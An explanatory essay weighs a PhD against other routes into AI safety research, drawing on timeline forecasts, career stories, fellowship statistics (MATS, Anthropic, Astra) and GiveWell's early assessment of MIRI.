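Adam Gleave's case for the PhD depends on having a supervisor who responds to new ideas every week. 80,000 Hours, however, describes students working alone for long periods with very little supervision or feedback, which some people thrive on and others find extremely difficult. Both descriptions are probably true of some research groups, so an applicant needs to know which kind is making the offer. Olah advises ignoring the label and comparing particular groups, whether at a university or a company, by how much one would learn from the people there. He thinks a PhD is quite often the better choice, because it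 gives some people more mentoring than any job open to them.

### The costs of working alone

An independent researcher avoids these drawbacks but has to learn academic methods and writing without a supervisor. Olah divides research skill into taste, the ability to choose good problems and good ways to attack them, and technique, the ability to carry out the work. Taste is probably harder to develop because of the slow feedback that Gleave also describes. Olah's shortcut is to list problems that seem important and ask a mentor to score each from one to ten, which someone without a mentor can't do.

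Olah thinks the best way to learn technique is to write code alongside a skilled colleague, because many small habits are hard to pass on otherwise. A self-taught researcher can read about the baselines, random seeds and confidence intervals on Gleave's list, but has nobody to point out when one is missing. 80,000 Hours has found that many people who try to study independently struggle without structure and mentoring. It recommends an advanced deep learning course by Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, but warns that the course is probably very hard to complete without a mentor.

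Independent researchers also lack the pressure to publish that teaches PhD students to write. *How to become an AI safety researcher* urges them to end each project with something others can use, such as a clear blog post or working code. Learning to write conference papers takes time away from research, which helps explain why the non-academics Krueger questioned had never done it.

These difficulties mainly affect people who work alone. An engineer at a good company or nonprofit has colleagues who can teach technique and often research taste. The difficulties therefore don't show that a PhD is better than a job.

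### What forecasts imply about starting a PhD

People who expect powerful AI soon often say that nobody has time for a PhD. Someone who starts one in autumn 2027 will finish in 2033 at the median pace, or in 2032 if it takes five years. Several forecasters expect AI to have overtaken human researchers by then.

The earliest of these dates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A student who starts in autumn 2027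 would be a few months into the degree when 2028 begins.

Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Dwarkesh Patel, an AI podcaster, expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). He also hosted a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would give someone who finished a PhD in 2033 seven years to use it.

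Such forecasts can change much faster than a student can finish a degree. Isshiki (2026), in the Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported that the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave May 2031 as a typical date for AI that writes software almost unaided, and July 2034 for superintelligence. That was about four years later than the group's earlier forecast. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the group expected AI to replace the best researchers in 2027. These milestones differ, as do the group members' views, but a student who chose a PhD in December 2025 because of the model's dates would have lost that reason within a year. The METR report, whose main evidence readers can't see, was the largest single influence on the November forecast.

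People can make a choice without settling on one date. In another invented example, which starts in 2027, a contributor without a PhD does one unit of useful safety work a year. A student does half a unit a year for six years and then two units a year as a research lead.

- If human safety research stops being useful in 2028, the contributor has done one unit and the student half a unit.
- If it stops in 2040, the contributor has done 13 units and the student 17.
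- The two paths are equal if it stops in 2036.

In this example, the PhD is the better choice for someone who thinks 2028 and 2040 equally likely, with 8.75 expected units against seven. The early date makes little difference because there is only one year to lose. The contributor's path is better if work done just before powerful AI arrives is so valuable that a year of it in the 2028 case is worth more than eight times a year in the 2040 case. People who feel the most urgency often believe something like this, but they also have to show that a newcomer could do useful work within that year, and many couldn't.

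The example also assumes that contributors never become leads and that a PhD makes a lead twice as productive. If some contributors do become leads, or a PhD raises a lead's productivity by less than that, the break-even date is later.

Supporters of long training can also reply that judgement will become more valuable as AI takes over coding and running experiments. According to 80,000 Hours, research leads already program less than contributors and need better research taste, the skill a PhD is supposed to teach. If AI does most of the contributors' work, a quick route into a contributor's job may not lead to a lasting career.

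Lifland and colleagues' forecast implies that this advantage will be brief. When they restrict their model to cases that match METR's estimate of the speed-up, AI's research taste is typically level with a median researcher's in September 2026. They inferred this from the pace of progress and didn't test AI's judgement directly. If they are right, only people with unusually good judgement will stay ahead of AI for long. If Erdil's date is more accurate, judgement could stay scarce well beyond the end of a PhD begun in 2027.

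Either way, the reply is a reason to learn judgement, but it doesn't show that a PhD is the quickest way to learn it. Gleave concedes that a PhD does little to teach students to judge whether a project would make AI safer, which is the judgement a safety researcher would need most if AI could run the experiments.

### Careers without a doctorate

Olah left university in Toronto to support an acquaintance whom police had accused of making bombs and a court later found innocent. In 2012 Olah won a Thiel Fellowship, which gives young people $100,000 to pursue their own projects instead of going to university. He says the approval mattered more than the money, because adults who had opposed his choices accepted them once an outside body had backed him.

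Olah spent about a year on 3D printing, then turned to machine learning through a seminar run by the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen. For six months or a year, Nielsen treated him much like a graduate student. Olah also gave talks at research groups. When Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI professor in Montreal, advertised for PhD students, Olah spent a week writing him an email. Bengio's group accepted him, but he didn't go. After Olah gave a talk at Google, the senior engineer Jeff Dean offered him an internship, which lasted two years. He later led interpretability teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. A university once encouraged him to apply for a professorship.

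Going without a degree caused problems that Olah hadn't expected. Almost all US work visas required an undergraduate degree, so he needed a special visa for people of extraordinary ability. He also missed the friendships and relationships that are easier to form at university. At Google the other interns were older PhD students, and when he wanted to make friends with people his own age, some called him "Dr. Olah" and asked to be his intern.

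Daniel Ziegler left a machine learning PhD at Stanford, spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI, and got the job. According to 80,000 Hours, he thought he needed to show that he could do the company's everyday work, so he prepared from a list of 50 key papers on deep reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error. Neel Nanda, who has no PhD, was leading Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team at 26, according to a summary of the podcast episode *Neel Nanda on Leading a Google DeepMind Team at 26*.

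John Wentworth worked as a data scientist for five years and became interested in agency, or what it is for something to pursue goals. He left his job in 2018, attended a MIRI summer programme and won a grant to work on AI safety. William Saunders took a master's degree, worked at Google, attended the same MIRI programme and started a PhD in machine learning. He left before writing a thesis and later joined OpenAI's alignment team. Both appear in *How to become an AI safety researcher*.

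These careers show that employers and funders sometimes judge people by their work. But few of these careers suggest that a researcher needs no academic training. Ziegler and Saunders had begun PhDs, and Olah had a mentor, a selective award and an offer of a PhD place. He had much of what a PhD provides, including the approval of people others trusted, without earning the degree.

Success stories can't show how often a route into the field works. Suppose 1,000 people try to enter without a PhD, another 100 take a PhD, and 20 from each group become research leads. Someone who interviews only the leads will meet 20 people from each route and may conclude that the routes work equally well, even though 2% succeeded without a PhD and 20% succeeded with one. Even those rates wouldn't show that the PhD caused the difference, because universities choose able applicants.

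*How to become an AI safety researcher* warns that its eleven interviewees aren't a random sample and that survivorship bias, the error of studying only those who succeeded, may affect its findings. The post mentions a joke that the real qualification for AI safety is dropping out of a PhD, but only three of the eleven had done so, and almost everyone else had finished a PhD or was doing one.

Olah says entry was easier when he started, because machine learning was a much smaller field and growing very fast relative to its size. Google Brain, Google's AI research group, had about 30 people when he joined.

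Olah hears from many people who want to follow his path, including some who will never appear in an interview. He says nearly everyone who emails him to ask about university should go, because few people work hard for long without outside pressure. To identify the exceptions, he suggests asking whether they have already finished a large project of their own without anyone making them.

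## How people enter the field without a PhD

Most people who made careers in AI safety without finishing a doctorate learned from an experienced researcher, and some met that researcher by luck. Fellowships offer the same mentorship to applicants who don't already know a researcher. These programs are the main evidence for the view that the field can train and certify people itself. The largest, MATS, had supported over 630 researchers by August 2026.

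### Before the fellowships

Most early newcomers came through LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. The Singularity Institute, which became MIRI in 2013, invited some LessWrong readers to the Bay Area as visiting fellows, and MIRI later ran workshops where mathematicians spent several days working on its problems. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, formed volunteer teams around short projects. Some companies, including Google, ran residencies that gave people without a doctorate about a year of training in machine learning research.

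*Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* reports Chris's conversations with organisers and newcomers at about the time MATS began. Remmelt, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, thought the camp drew in people who had been following the field without taking part and showed them that they could do something useful. But teams often chose poor projects, and mentors who weren't interested in those projects didn't come back, so the camp decided to let mentors propose the projects. At the time, Redwood Research was running a bootcamp to turn strong Python programmers into machine learning engineers.

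JJ Hepburn, whose organisation AI Safety Support advised newcomers, suspected that the hard part was assessing them. Some were capable but had no way to show it, since they couldn't put "I read Less Wrong a lot" on an application. Hepburn also pointed out that small differences grow, because someone who comes 50th for 50 places gains a mark of approval to show the next selector and someone who comes 53rd does not.

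Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, recruited 14 people from an introductory course on AI safety. They worked through shared readings for a few months, summarised and extended a piece of research, and then tried an open problem. Hubinger gave each of them half an hour a week at first, then kept half the group and gave each person an hour a week. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative handled the interviews and logistics. Hubinger thought people learn the subject most easily by copying the understanding of someone they can question. MATS grew out of this arrangement and still works in much the same way, with mentors supplying research judgement and staff doing most of the rest.

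### MATS from application to job

Anyone who is at least 18 when the MATS programme starts can apply. *Summer 2025*, a MATS page for applicants, compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors, because applicants choose particular mentors and the mentors choose among them.

For summer 2026, 2,203 people filled in MATS's general application form, which takes most people an hour or two. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, leaving 1,991. Language models then scored these applicants against written rubrics, and 804 went on to apply to streams, MATS's term for individual mentors or groups of mentors. The streams invited 519 of them to a work test or interview and ranked 189. MATS offered places to 126, or 5.7% of the original 2,203. These figures come from *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of MATS's May 2026 review of its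 own selection process (MATS, 2026).

Three-quarters of these applicants chose the empirical track, where MATS calculates the overall score as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS scores technical execution as 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. It multiplies the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the chosen streams, by 0.85 if it comes from a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it comes from a distant one.

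If two applicants both score 80 for research skills, 70 for technical execution and 70 for soft skills, the one with directly relevant experience gets 75 points overall and the one from a distant field gets 59. A perfect technical score would raise the second applicant only to 69.5. The scoring formula has no term for a degree, though doctoral research would presumably raise the research score. A doctorate in a distant subject counts for much less than one in machine learning.

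Fellows then work full time for 10 to 12 weeks, usually on their own project, which they define with their mentor. They complete two milestones, which in the past have been a research plan and a poster for a symposium. Each fellow has a research manager, who checks in regularly and can help with a stalled project, a job application or a conference submission. Most fellows work in Berkeley or London, where they share an office with others in the cohort.

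MATS has changed its terms several times. For winter 2023–24, it cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, or $4,800 a month, which paid for about 18 more places. In a survey of earlier fellows, respondents said they would have taken part for $2,160 a month on average, and 35% said they would have done so unpaid. MATS acknowledged that the survey couldn't include anyone the stipend had put off. One respondent said the money showed that the programme was serious and expected serious people.

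For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. The ten-week autumn cohort got $5,000 a month, according to MATS. For winter 2027, MATS is offering a stipend of $6,400 a month and, on technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing. The computing money could total more than $40,000 over the 12 weeks, enough for far larger experiments than the budget of a year before.

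After the first phase, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, which MATS also funds. About 75% continue. MATS bases its decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones. The process resembles conference peer review, except that reviewers can have ties to MATS. In winter 2023–24, for example, former MATS fellows graded the research plans.

The extension accounts for about 60% of the time fellows spend at MATS, so it matters to the comparison with a PhD. A fellow who stays for the longest extension gets about 15 months of supported research. Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years, so even the full programme covers only a quarter of that time.

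### The degrees that fellows hold

MATS has published the education levels of the people it admitted in two cohorts, and of the people who applied in later ones.

| Cohort | Group | Bachelor's or less | Master's | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Admitted | 37% | 40% | 23% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Admitted | 41% | 30% | 28% |
| Summer 2024 | Applied | 46% | 32% | 20% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Applied | 40% | 34% | 24% |
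| Summer 2025 | Applied | 38% | 33% | 27% |
| Winter 2026 | Applied | 37% | 36% | 28% |

In the two admitted cohorts, current students count at the level they were studying for, so the doctorate column includes PhD students. Only 10% of the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort had finished a PhD, and about 70% neither had one nor were studying for one. Just 3% had no college education, so for most fellows the programme replaces only the later part of a university education.

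In MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants with doctorates rose from 20% to 28% up to winter 2026, and the share with at most a bachelor's degree fell from 46% to 37%, although the written summary says that applicants have slowly become less credentialed. The summary may rest on the figures for summer 2026, when the doctoral share apparently dropped to 8%, but the shares for that cohort add up to only 75% and are probably incomplete. The table can't show whether a doctorate improves an applicant's chances, because MATS hasn't published both sets of figures for the same cohort. Answering that question requires the statistical tests MATS has since run on its selection.

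### What the job figures measure

MATS often reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and that about 10% have co-founded organisations in the field, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In an earlier announcement, from autumn 2025, MATS based both figures only on alumni who had finished before 2025. That was sensible, since 75 of the 98 fellows in the latest cohort were moving on to the extension and hadn't yet had to find a job.

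The figure shows that most fellows stay in the field, but not how many would have entered it anyway. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely have been doing that winter without the programme. Of the fellows, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said the same with a mentor, and only 21% said working at a technology company outside alignment. More than a third of the cohort had therefore already chosen the subject. MATS accepted one applicant in seven that winter, and a programme that selective would probably produce impressive alumni even if it taught them little.

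Mentors also thought that, within a year, 77% of 56 fellows from that winter could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company and 16% could found a new safety organisation. These are the opinions of people who had chosen the fellows. A 2025 survey about careers received answers from 123 alumni, but MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to reply.

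Fellows in the winter 2023–24 MATS programme reported fewer obstacles to a safety career at the end than at the start, and mentorship was one of the obstacles that shrank the most. But over 60% still regarded their publication record as an obstacle, and fellows worried more about funding than before. A place at MATS evidently hadn't replaced published papers for employers and funders.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Astra

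AI companies now run their own fellowships. Anthropic announced the first in December 2024, with six-month places for 10 to 15 people (Rumage, 2026, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*). OpenAI followed in April 2026. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship, whose mentors come from many organisations. The table below gives the terms for 2026, except for MATS, where it gives those for winter 2027.

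| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Astra, empirical stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, then a possible 6–12 months | 4 months, with a possible extension | Just under 5 months | About 5 months |
| Pay | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | $3,850 a week | A monthly stipend | $8,400 a month |
| Computing | Up to $16,000 a month | About $15,000 a month | API credits and other resources | Up to $15,000 a month |
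| Skills sought | Strong reasoning and research potential | Fluent Python and a strong technical background | Research ability, technical judgement and execution | Strong Python, basic machine learning and AI safety |
| References | Yes | Yes | Yes | At least two |

OpenAI (2026) did not state the stipend when it announced the programme, and referred applicants to the application form for details of pay. It said it would prioritise research ability, technical judgement and execution over specific credentials, but it required reference contacts. Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. It had already said in its first call for fellows that it was just as interested in able people who were new to the field.

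Constellation doesn't require experience in AI safety either, but its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* encourages applicants to name at least one referee from Constellation's network where possible. A skilled programmer from outside the field can meet every technical requirement and still lack such a referee.

The company programmes offer less access than their names suggest. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open-source models and publicly available services, and OpenAI's fellows have no access to internal systems. Fellows do get a mentor who knows the company's research and, at Anthropic, funding for computing that few university students could match. David Krueger has complained that researchers feel they must join a company to study its best models. His complaint applies to fellows too, because they get that access only if the company hires them afterwards.

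Anthropic hires many of its fellows. On a job page from early 2026, it said that over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts had received a full-time offer and over 80% had produced papers. Later that year, after more than 200 people had taken part, it reported that over 35% had joined the company and over 65% had published work from the fellowship. The figures measure slightly different things, since some people decline offers and some papers take time to appear. The programme had also grown very quickly, and newer cohorts may have done less well.

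The fellowship gives the company a four-month trial in which to see how a fellow chooses between experiments, responds to a bad result and writes up the work. Employers usually try to infer this kind of judgement from a doctorate when they hire research leads. The trial costs roughly $65,000 in pay for each fellow and nearly as much again for computing, which may explain why smaller organisations rely on MATS and Astra instead.

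Over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research during the fellowship and now runs a team at Redwood. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, on a scenario that became *AI 2027*, and later co-founded the AI Futures Project. Their forecasts are among those that lead some people to skip a PhD.

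### Courses and programmes for people from other fields

Courses teach the background that fellowships assume. ARENA, a bootcamp in London that lasts four to five weeks, trains engineers who want to move into alignment. It pays for travel, visas, accommodation and meals, and asks applicants to know Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Anyone can also work through its curriculum online without being admitted. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, including one on strategy for advanced AI and one on governance.

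The next step is often a part-time project. SPAR pairs unpaid participants with mentors online. It admitted about 18% of applicants in autumn 2025, according to one person's log of their applications, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025). LASR Labs in London puts fellows into small teams that take a project from conception to publication in 13 weeks. ERA runs a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge that also covers governance.

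In its advice to applicants, MATS recommends ARENA and SPAR, and also a master's degree or PhD in AI safety under a strong supervisor. Although the fellowship is supposed to replace a doctorate, it treats one as good preparation because MATS wants evidence of research ability, which a doctorate can supply. Applicants without a PhD may therefore have to compete against people who have spent several years doing research full time.

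Some programmes are for people who already have a doctorate in another subject. *PIBBSS research residency 2026* describes a six-week residency for people with a research background in mathematics, each of whom gets a mentor. Participants should finish with a research proposal in mathematical alignment, which the organisers help them submit to outside funders. The programme is short because participants already know how to do research and mainly need a problem and an introduction to funders.

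The MATS Residency, which opened for applications in August 2026, lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. Its Bridge track is for academics, industry researchers and recent PhDs with expertise in a neighbouring field. The Anchor track offers a two-year staff post to people who would rather not do a PhD or a postdoc, and the Incubation track supports people who want to start a research programme or organisation. Residents earn between $155,000 and $285,000 a year, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*.

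Applicants to the Residency don't need a doctorate or a long list of publications. They have to send two references and a sample of their best work. If the work is confidential, MATS accepts referees' accounts of it instead. The form asks for the applicant's highest degree, but MATS says it doesn't assess that part. Apart from the references, this is close to Yudkowsky's ideal of looking at the argument and ignoring its author.

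Changing fields is still hard for people who can't leave their current work. One person Chris interviewed was trying to move from pure mathematics into alignment during a postdoc, but found the postdoc too demanding to combine with anything else. A paid residency would have solved that problem, but it would have meant leaving an academic career that may be difficult to resume.

### Independent research on grants

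People who don't get a fellowship, or don't want one, can apply for a grant to do their own research. MATS lists the Transformative AI Fund, Coefficient Giving, Manifund, Founders Pledge, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute as possible sources, but gives no typical grant sizes or success rates. One of Chris's anonymous interviewees argued that funders should support anyone with the aptitude who was willing to try, and estimated the cost at $60,000 a year for each researcher. Astra's pay is equivalent to about $100,000 a year, and Anthropic's stipend to about $200,000.

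The people Chris interviewed described grants as an insecure way to live. Adam Shimi, who coordinated mentors for AI Safety Camp, said that a first grant was easy enough to get but that nobody had a plan for long-term funding outside the companies. Funding was hard to get without personal recommendations, which put researchers outside American and British social circles at a disadvantage. In France, grant-holders had to work out their own taxes and save in case they lost their income, and could struggle to rent a flat without an employment contract. A year spent on alignment could also interrupt a previous career.

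PhD students normally get an explanation when an idea fails, but a grant doesn't come with a supervisor. Richard, a researcher who had received funding and then left the field, said money was the biggest barrier, but that beginners also struggle to know what to study and how. Hepburn knew people who had applied to one fund, been rejected without feedback and decided never to apply again.

*Research Without Permission* is by a former product manager with no academic credentials in AI, who applied for jobs at FAR.AI, Anthropic and OpenAI and for two fellowships, and got none of them. Some organisations never replied. Friends who read the author's essays online were kind but never challenged them. Strangers on forums and in AI discussion groups did, and the author found this the most useful response. Forum review can therefore give an outsider some of the criticism that a supervisor would provide,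 but not a reference or an income.

Shared offices partly relieve the isolation of working alone. FAR Labs in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI take applications from independent researchers. In Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, researchers work from its Berkeley centre alongside more than a hundred others. They receive housing, travel and meals but no stipend, although Constellation may help people who can't afford to come. An independent researcher who already has money can therefore buy or successfully apply for most of what a fellowship provides, except a mentor who is obliged to read their work.

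Fellowships have probably drawn many people away from working alone. Almost a quarter of the MATS fellows in winter 2023–24 would otherwise have been doing alignment research without a mentor, and the programme gave them one.

### Whether fellowships open the field or guard it

MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 15% in winter 2023–24. In summer 2025 it admitted 4.3% of those who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The rate for summer 2026 was 5.7%. Anthropic's programme is probably harder to get into. Cleverhack cites an estimate that it accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications, and puts acceptance rates at most other selective full-time programmes between 3% and 10%.

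The field is taking in more newcomers even though the MATS acceptance rate has fallen. Between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, the number of MATS places doubled from 63 to 126, while applications rose fivefold, from 429 to 2,203. MATS had also shortened its application form, which makes it easier for people with little chance of admission to apply.

Applying to programmes takes a lot of time, even when it ends in rejection. Yeedrag logged about 61 hours on applications to seven programmes, including five hours on a research exercise for Astra that ended in a presentation. The MATS application alone took 22 hours and was rejected despite a perfect score on the coding test. Astra, ERA and SPAR all made offers. Yeedrag was a strong applicant with two good referees, a manager from an internship in AI testing and a professor who had supervised a first-author paper. The mixed results suggest that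 the programmes disagree about merit or measure it with a lot of noise, and either way a single rejection is weak evidence about ability. Many people seem to believe this, since 569 of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS, or 26%, had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

Coding tests are fairer to outsiders than a degree requirement would be, because anyone with a computer can practise for them. In winter 2023–24, 40% of the people MATS accepted had perfect coding scores, compared with 15% of all applicants who took the test or had a score on file. But MATS, Astra, Anthropic, OpenAI and the MATS Residency also ask for references, which require having worked with somebody whose opinion counts. A university student can usually get a reference from a professor, while a self-taught researcher often has nobody to ask.

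The programmes also cluster in Berkeley and London, with a few in Cambridge and Washington. Fellows who work there meet likely employers informally. Some programmes allow remote work, but MATS prefers people to come in person and Astra considers remote places only in rare cases. Immigration rules also limit applicants' choices. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas, so its fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Astra supports some American visas, and about half of MATS fellows come from abroad.

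Another complaint is about what the programmes select for. One prominent critic within the field argues that the typical MATS fellow has become worse with each recent cohort, and that half of the fellows couldn't explain by the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The critic blames demand from companies that want machine learning engineers. A MATS leader disputed this, saying that coding scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had all improved, and that most mentors now want people who can run experiments. Both may be right, because they are judging different skills, but neither published figures that would let outsiders check.

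In one exchange, a mentor thought that most projects at a recent MATS poster session were shallow, and that fellows' careers benefit most from work that others can easily recognise. The mentor had started choosing fellows who would be content to sit and think for the whole programme. Critics of the PhD say that pressure to publish steers students away from the hardest questions, but a fellow with 12 weeks to produce a poster and earn an extension has even less reason to attempt them. Another participant, who had no PhD and no coding skills, said it was very hard to find a mentor who offered room just to think about intelligence.

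MATS has defended its strict selection mainly by citing the demands on mentors' time. In winter 2023–24, 74% of mentors would otherwise have spent that time on their own research, which MATS considers highly valuable. MATS also expects most of its impact to come from a small number of exceptional people, and concludes that it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". This rule is reasonable for one programme with few places, but if every programme follows it and relies on the same referees and tests, the same strong people may be rejected repeatedly, as Hepburn feared.

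Besides mentors' time, the number of fellows MATS admits depends on how it judges mentors and how much its donors give, both of which could change. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who offered for winter 2026. It turns away mentors it considers less promising, which may well be right, since a poor mentor could waste a fellow's time. In winter 2023–24 it also lacked the money to admit as many fellows as its chosen mentors wanted.

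MATS has responded by moving from two cohorts a year to three in 2026 and opening the Residency. It says it looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook". If each cohort takes about 120 fellows, the third adds about 120 places a year, compared with 2,203 applicants for a single summer.

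## How funders judged an institute outside academia: MIRI from 2011 to 2017

Fellowships, institutes and independent researchers all need funders who will trust people without the usual academic record, but funders seldom publish how they decide. The best-documented exception concerns MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published his doubts about the Institute and his later change of mind. The funder he went on to lead also published its reasons for two grants. In June 2010 he wrote in a post for GiveWell (2010) that he didn't see the Institute as a strong opportunity for donors, but would keep learning and might change his mind in either direction.

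### Asking for endorsements

In early 2011, Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Institute and published his notes. The Institute was spending about $500,000 a year. The technology investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 over the past year, between a third and a half of its income.

Karnofsky agreed with the Institute that a badly designed AI could threaten humanity's survival and that it would do enormous good if a safe one came first. But he doubted that this team could help make that happen. Since he knew little about AI research, he gave his own intuitions little weight and looked at how better-informed people responded to the Institute's arguments. The famous ones mostly ignored them, and those he knew personally shared his objections.

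The staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as their most impressive supporters. Tallinn had spent several days asking around the Bay Area for a good rebuttal of the Institute's ideas and hadn't found one. Karnofsky said a conversation with Tallinn might help change his mind. He also wanted to see achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, publications or commercial products. The Institute's existing publications were in philosophy, and he doubted their relevance. Its mission didn't strictly require such achievements, but he reasoned that people with rare insight ought to be able to turn some of it into success that outsiders could recognise. Trying to do so would also test them against something other than their own intuitions.

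The staff agreed about academic journals, and two were already trying to publish in them, partly for prestige. They were warier of patents and products, because general techniques for building AI might speed up the danger they wanted to prevent. Karnofsky suggested harmless products, such as translation software, but didn't persuade them. Nobody in the conversation brought up degrees. Karnofsky wanted evidence of unusual ability, which a doctorate would have shown only weakly.

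Karnofsky spoke to Tallinn in May. According to the transcript (GiveWell, 2011), Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general-purpose AI at Google, as telling AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit that he was right. Despite this praise from someone with relevant expertise, Karnofsky thought some of the Institute's work was far too early, and compared it to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

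### The 2012 critique

In May 2012, Karnofsky posted a long critique on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell wouldn't recommend the Institute. He had avoided arguing about the substance because he thought others were better qualified. After many conversations with supporters and critics, he decided that his objections were relevant and that nobody had answered them clearly.

Karnofsky first objected that a theory of safe AI would be unreliable without experiments. Even if 100 of the world's best experts had checked the design of a superhuman AI and believed its goals were safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He also thought the Institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who can accept or reject it, whereas an agent would act on the result itself. Karnofsky expected advanced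 AI to work as a tool by default, which he thought much safer. Finally, he argued that AI would probably change the world so much before reaching human level that any theory written in 2012 would be useless.

The rest of the critique, which a LessWrong user reposted separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, concerned the organisation. Karnofsky wrote that if the Institute had argued such important claims well, it ought to have won better endorsements. He gave little weight to the support of Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil because he had never seen either of them endorse the Institute's specific views, and from their talks he thought they disagreed with it.

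He complained that the Institute published little for its size and had no clear goals. He also complained that it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He saw "no qualifications or achievements" that showed its staff were suited to the task. He advised donors who cared about the cause to put their money into a fund for later use. He said more impressive achievements or endorsements could change his mind, and he promised to read up to 50,000 words of the Institute's official replies.

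Nick Beckstead and Dario Amodei commented on a draft of the critique, though Karnofsky noted that their comments didn't imply agreement. Beckstead later led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI, and Amodei became a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy.

### The Institute's reply

The Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had also seen the draft and told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had failed to answer in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this in the Institute's favour. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, published in July, Muehlhauser (2012) conceded that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it hadn't tried very hard to get them. He thought it more impressive that the leading AI textbook, co-written by Stuart Russell of Berkeley, discussed work by Yudkowsky and others connected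 with the Institute. The textbook left out machine ethics, an older and much larger academic field.

Muehlhauser proposed a division of labour. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed at Oxford, could supply peer-reviewed papers, conferences and academic respectability, while the Singularity Institute could pursue ideas that seemed strange to mainstream researchers and find talented people in unusual ways. Bostrom had said much the same, adding that a university base made it easier to reach policymakers and the media, and that an independent institute could more easily hire people with non-standard backgrounds.

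Muehlhauser rejected the suggestion about commercial products because he thought they would distract from the mission. He also disputed the idea that advanced AI would remain a tool. Even if the first six teams built only tools, he wrote, a seventh could build an agent, because agents are powerful and people have reasons to want them. AI companies have since developed agents for those reasons, so the institute's forecast on this point was better than its critic's.

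### Why the experts had been silent

Karnofsky gave his own account of what happened next in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). In 2012 he had assumed that any important topic has a community of experts who can be identified by their credentials. He reasoned that if those experts didn't endorse the Institute's arguments, they probably had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to publish. His distinction between tools and agents seemed likely to be one of these counterarguments, so the experts' silence made him more confident in his objection.

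How much an expert's silence counts against an argument depends on how likely the expert is to have examined it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and that an expert who examines it would endorse it 80% of the time if it is sound and 10% of the time if it is flawed. If the expert has certainly examined it and says nothing in its favour, the chance that it is sound falls to 18%. If there is only a 5% chance that the expert examined it, silence lowers the figure only to 49%.

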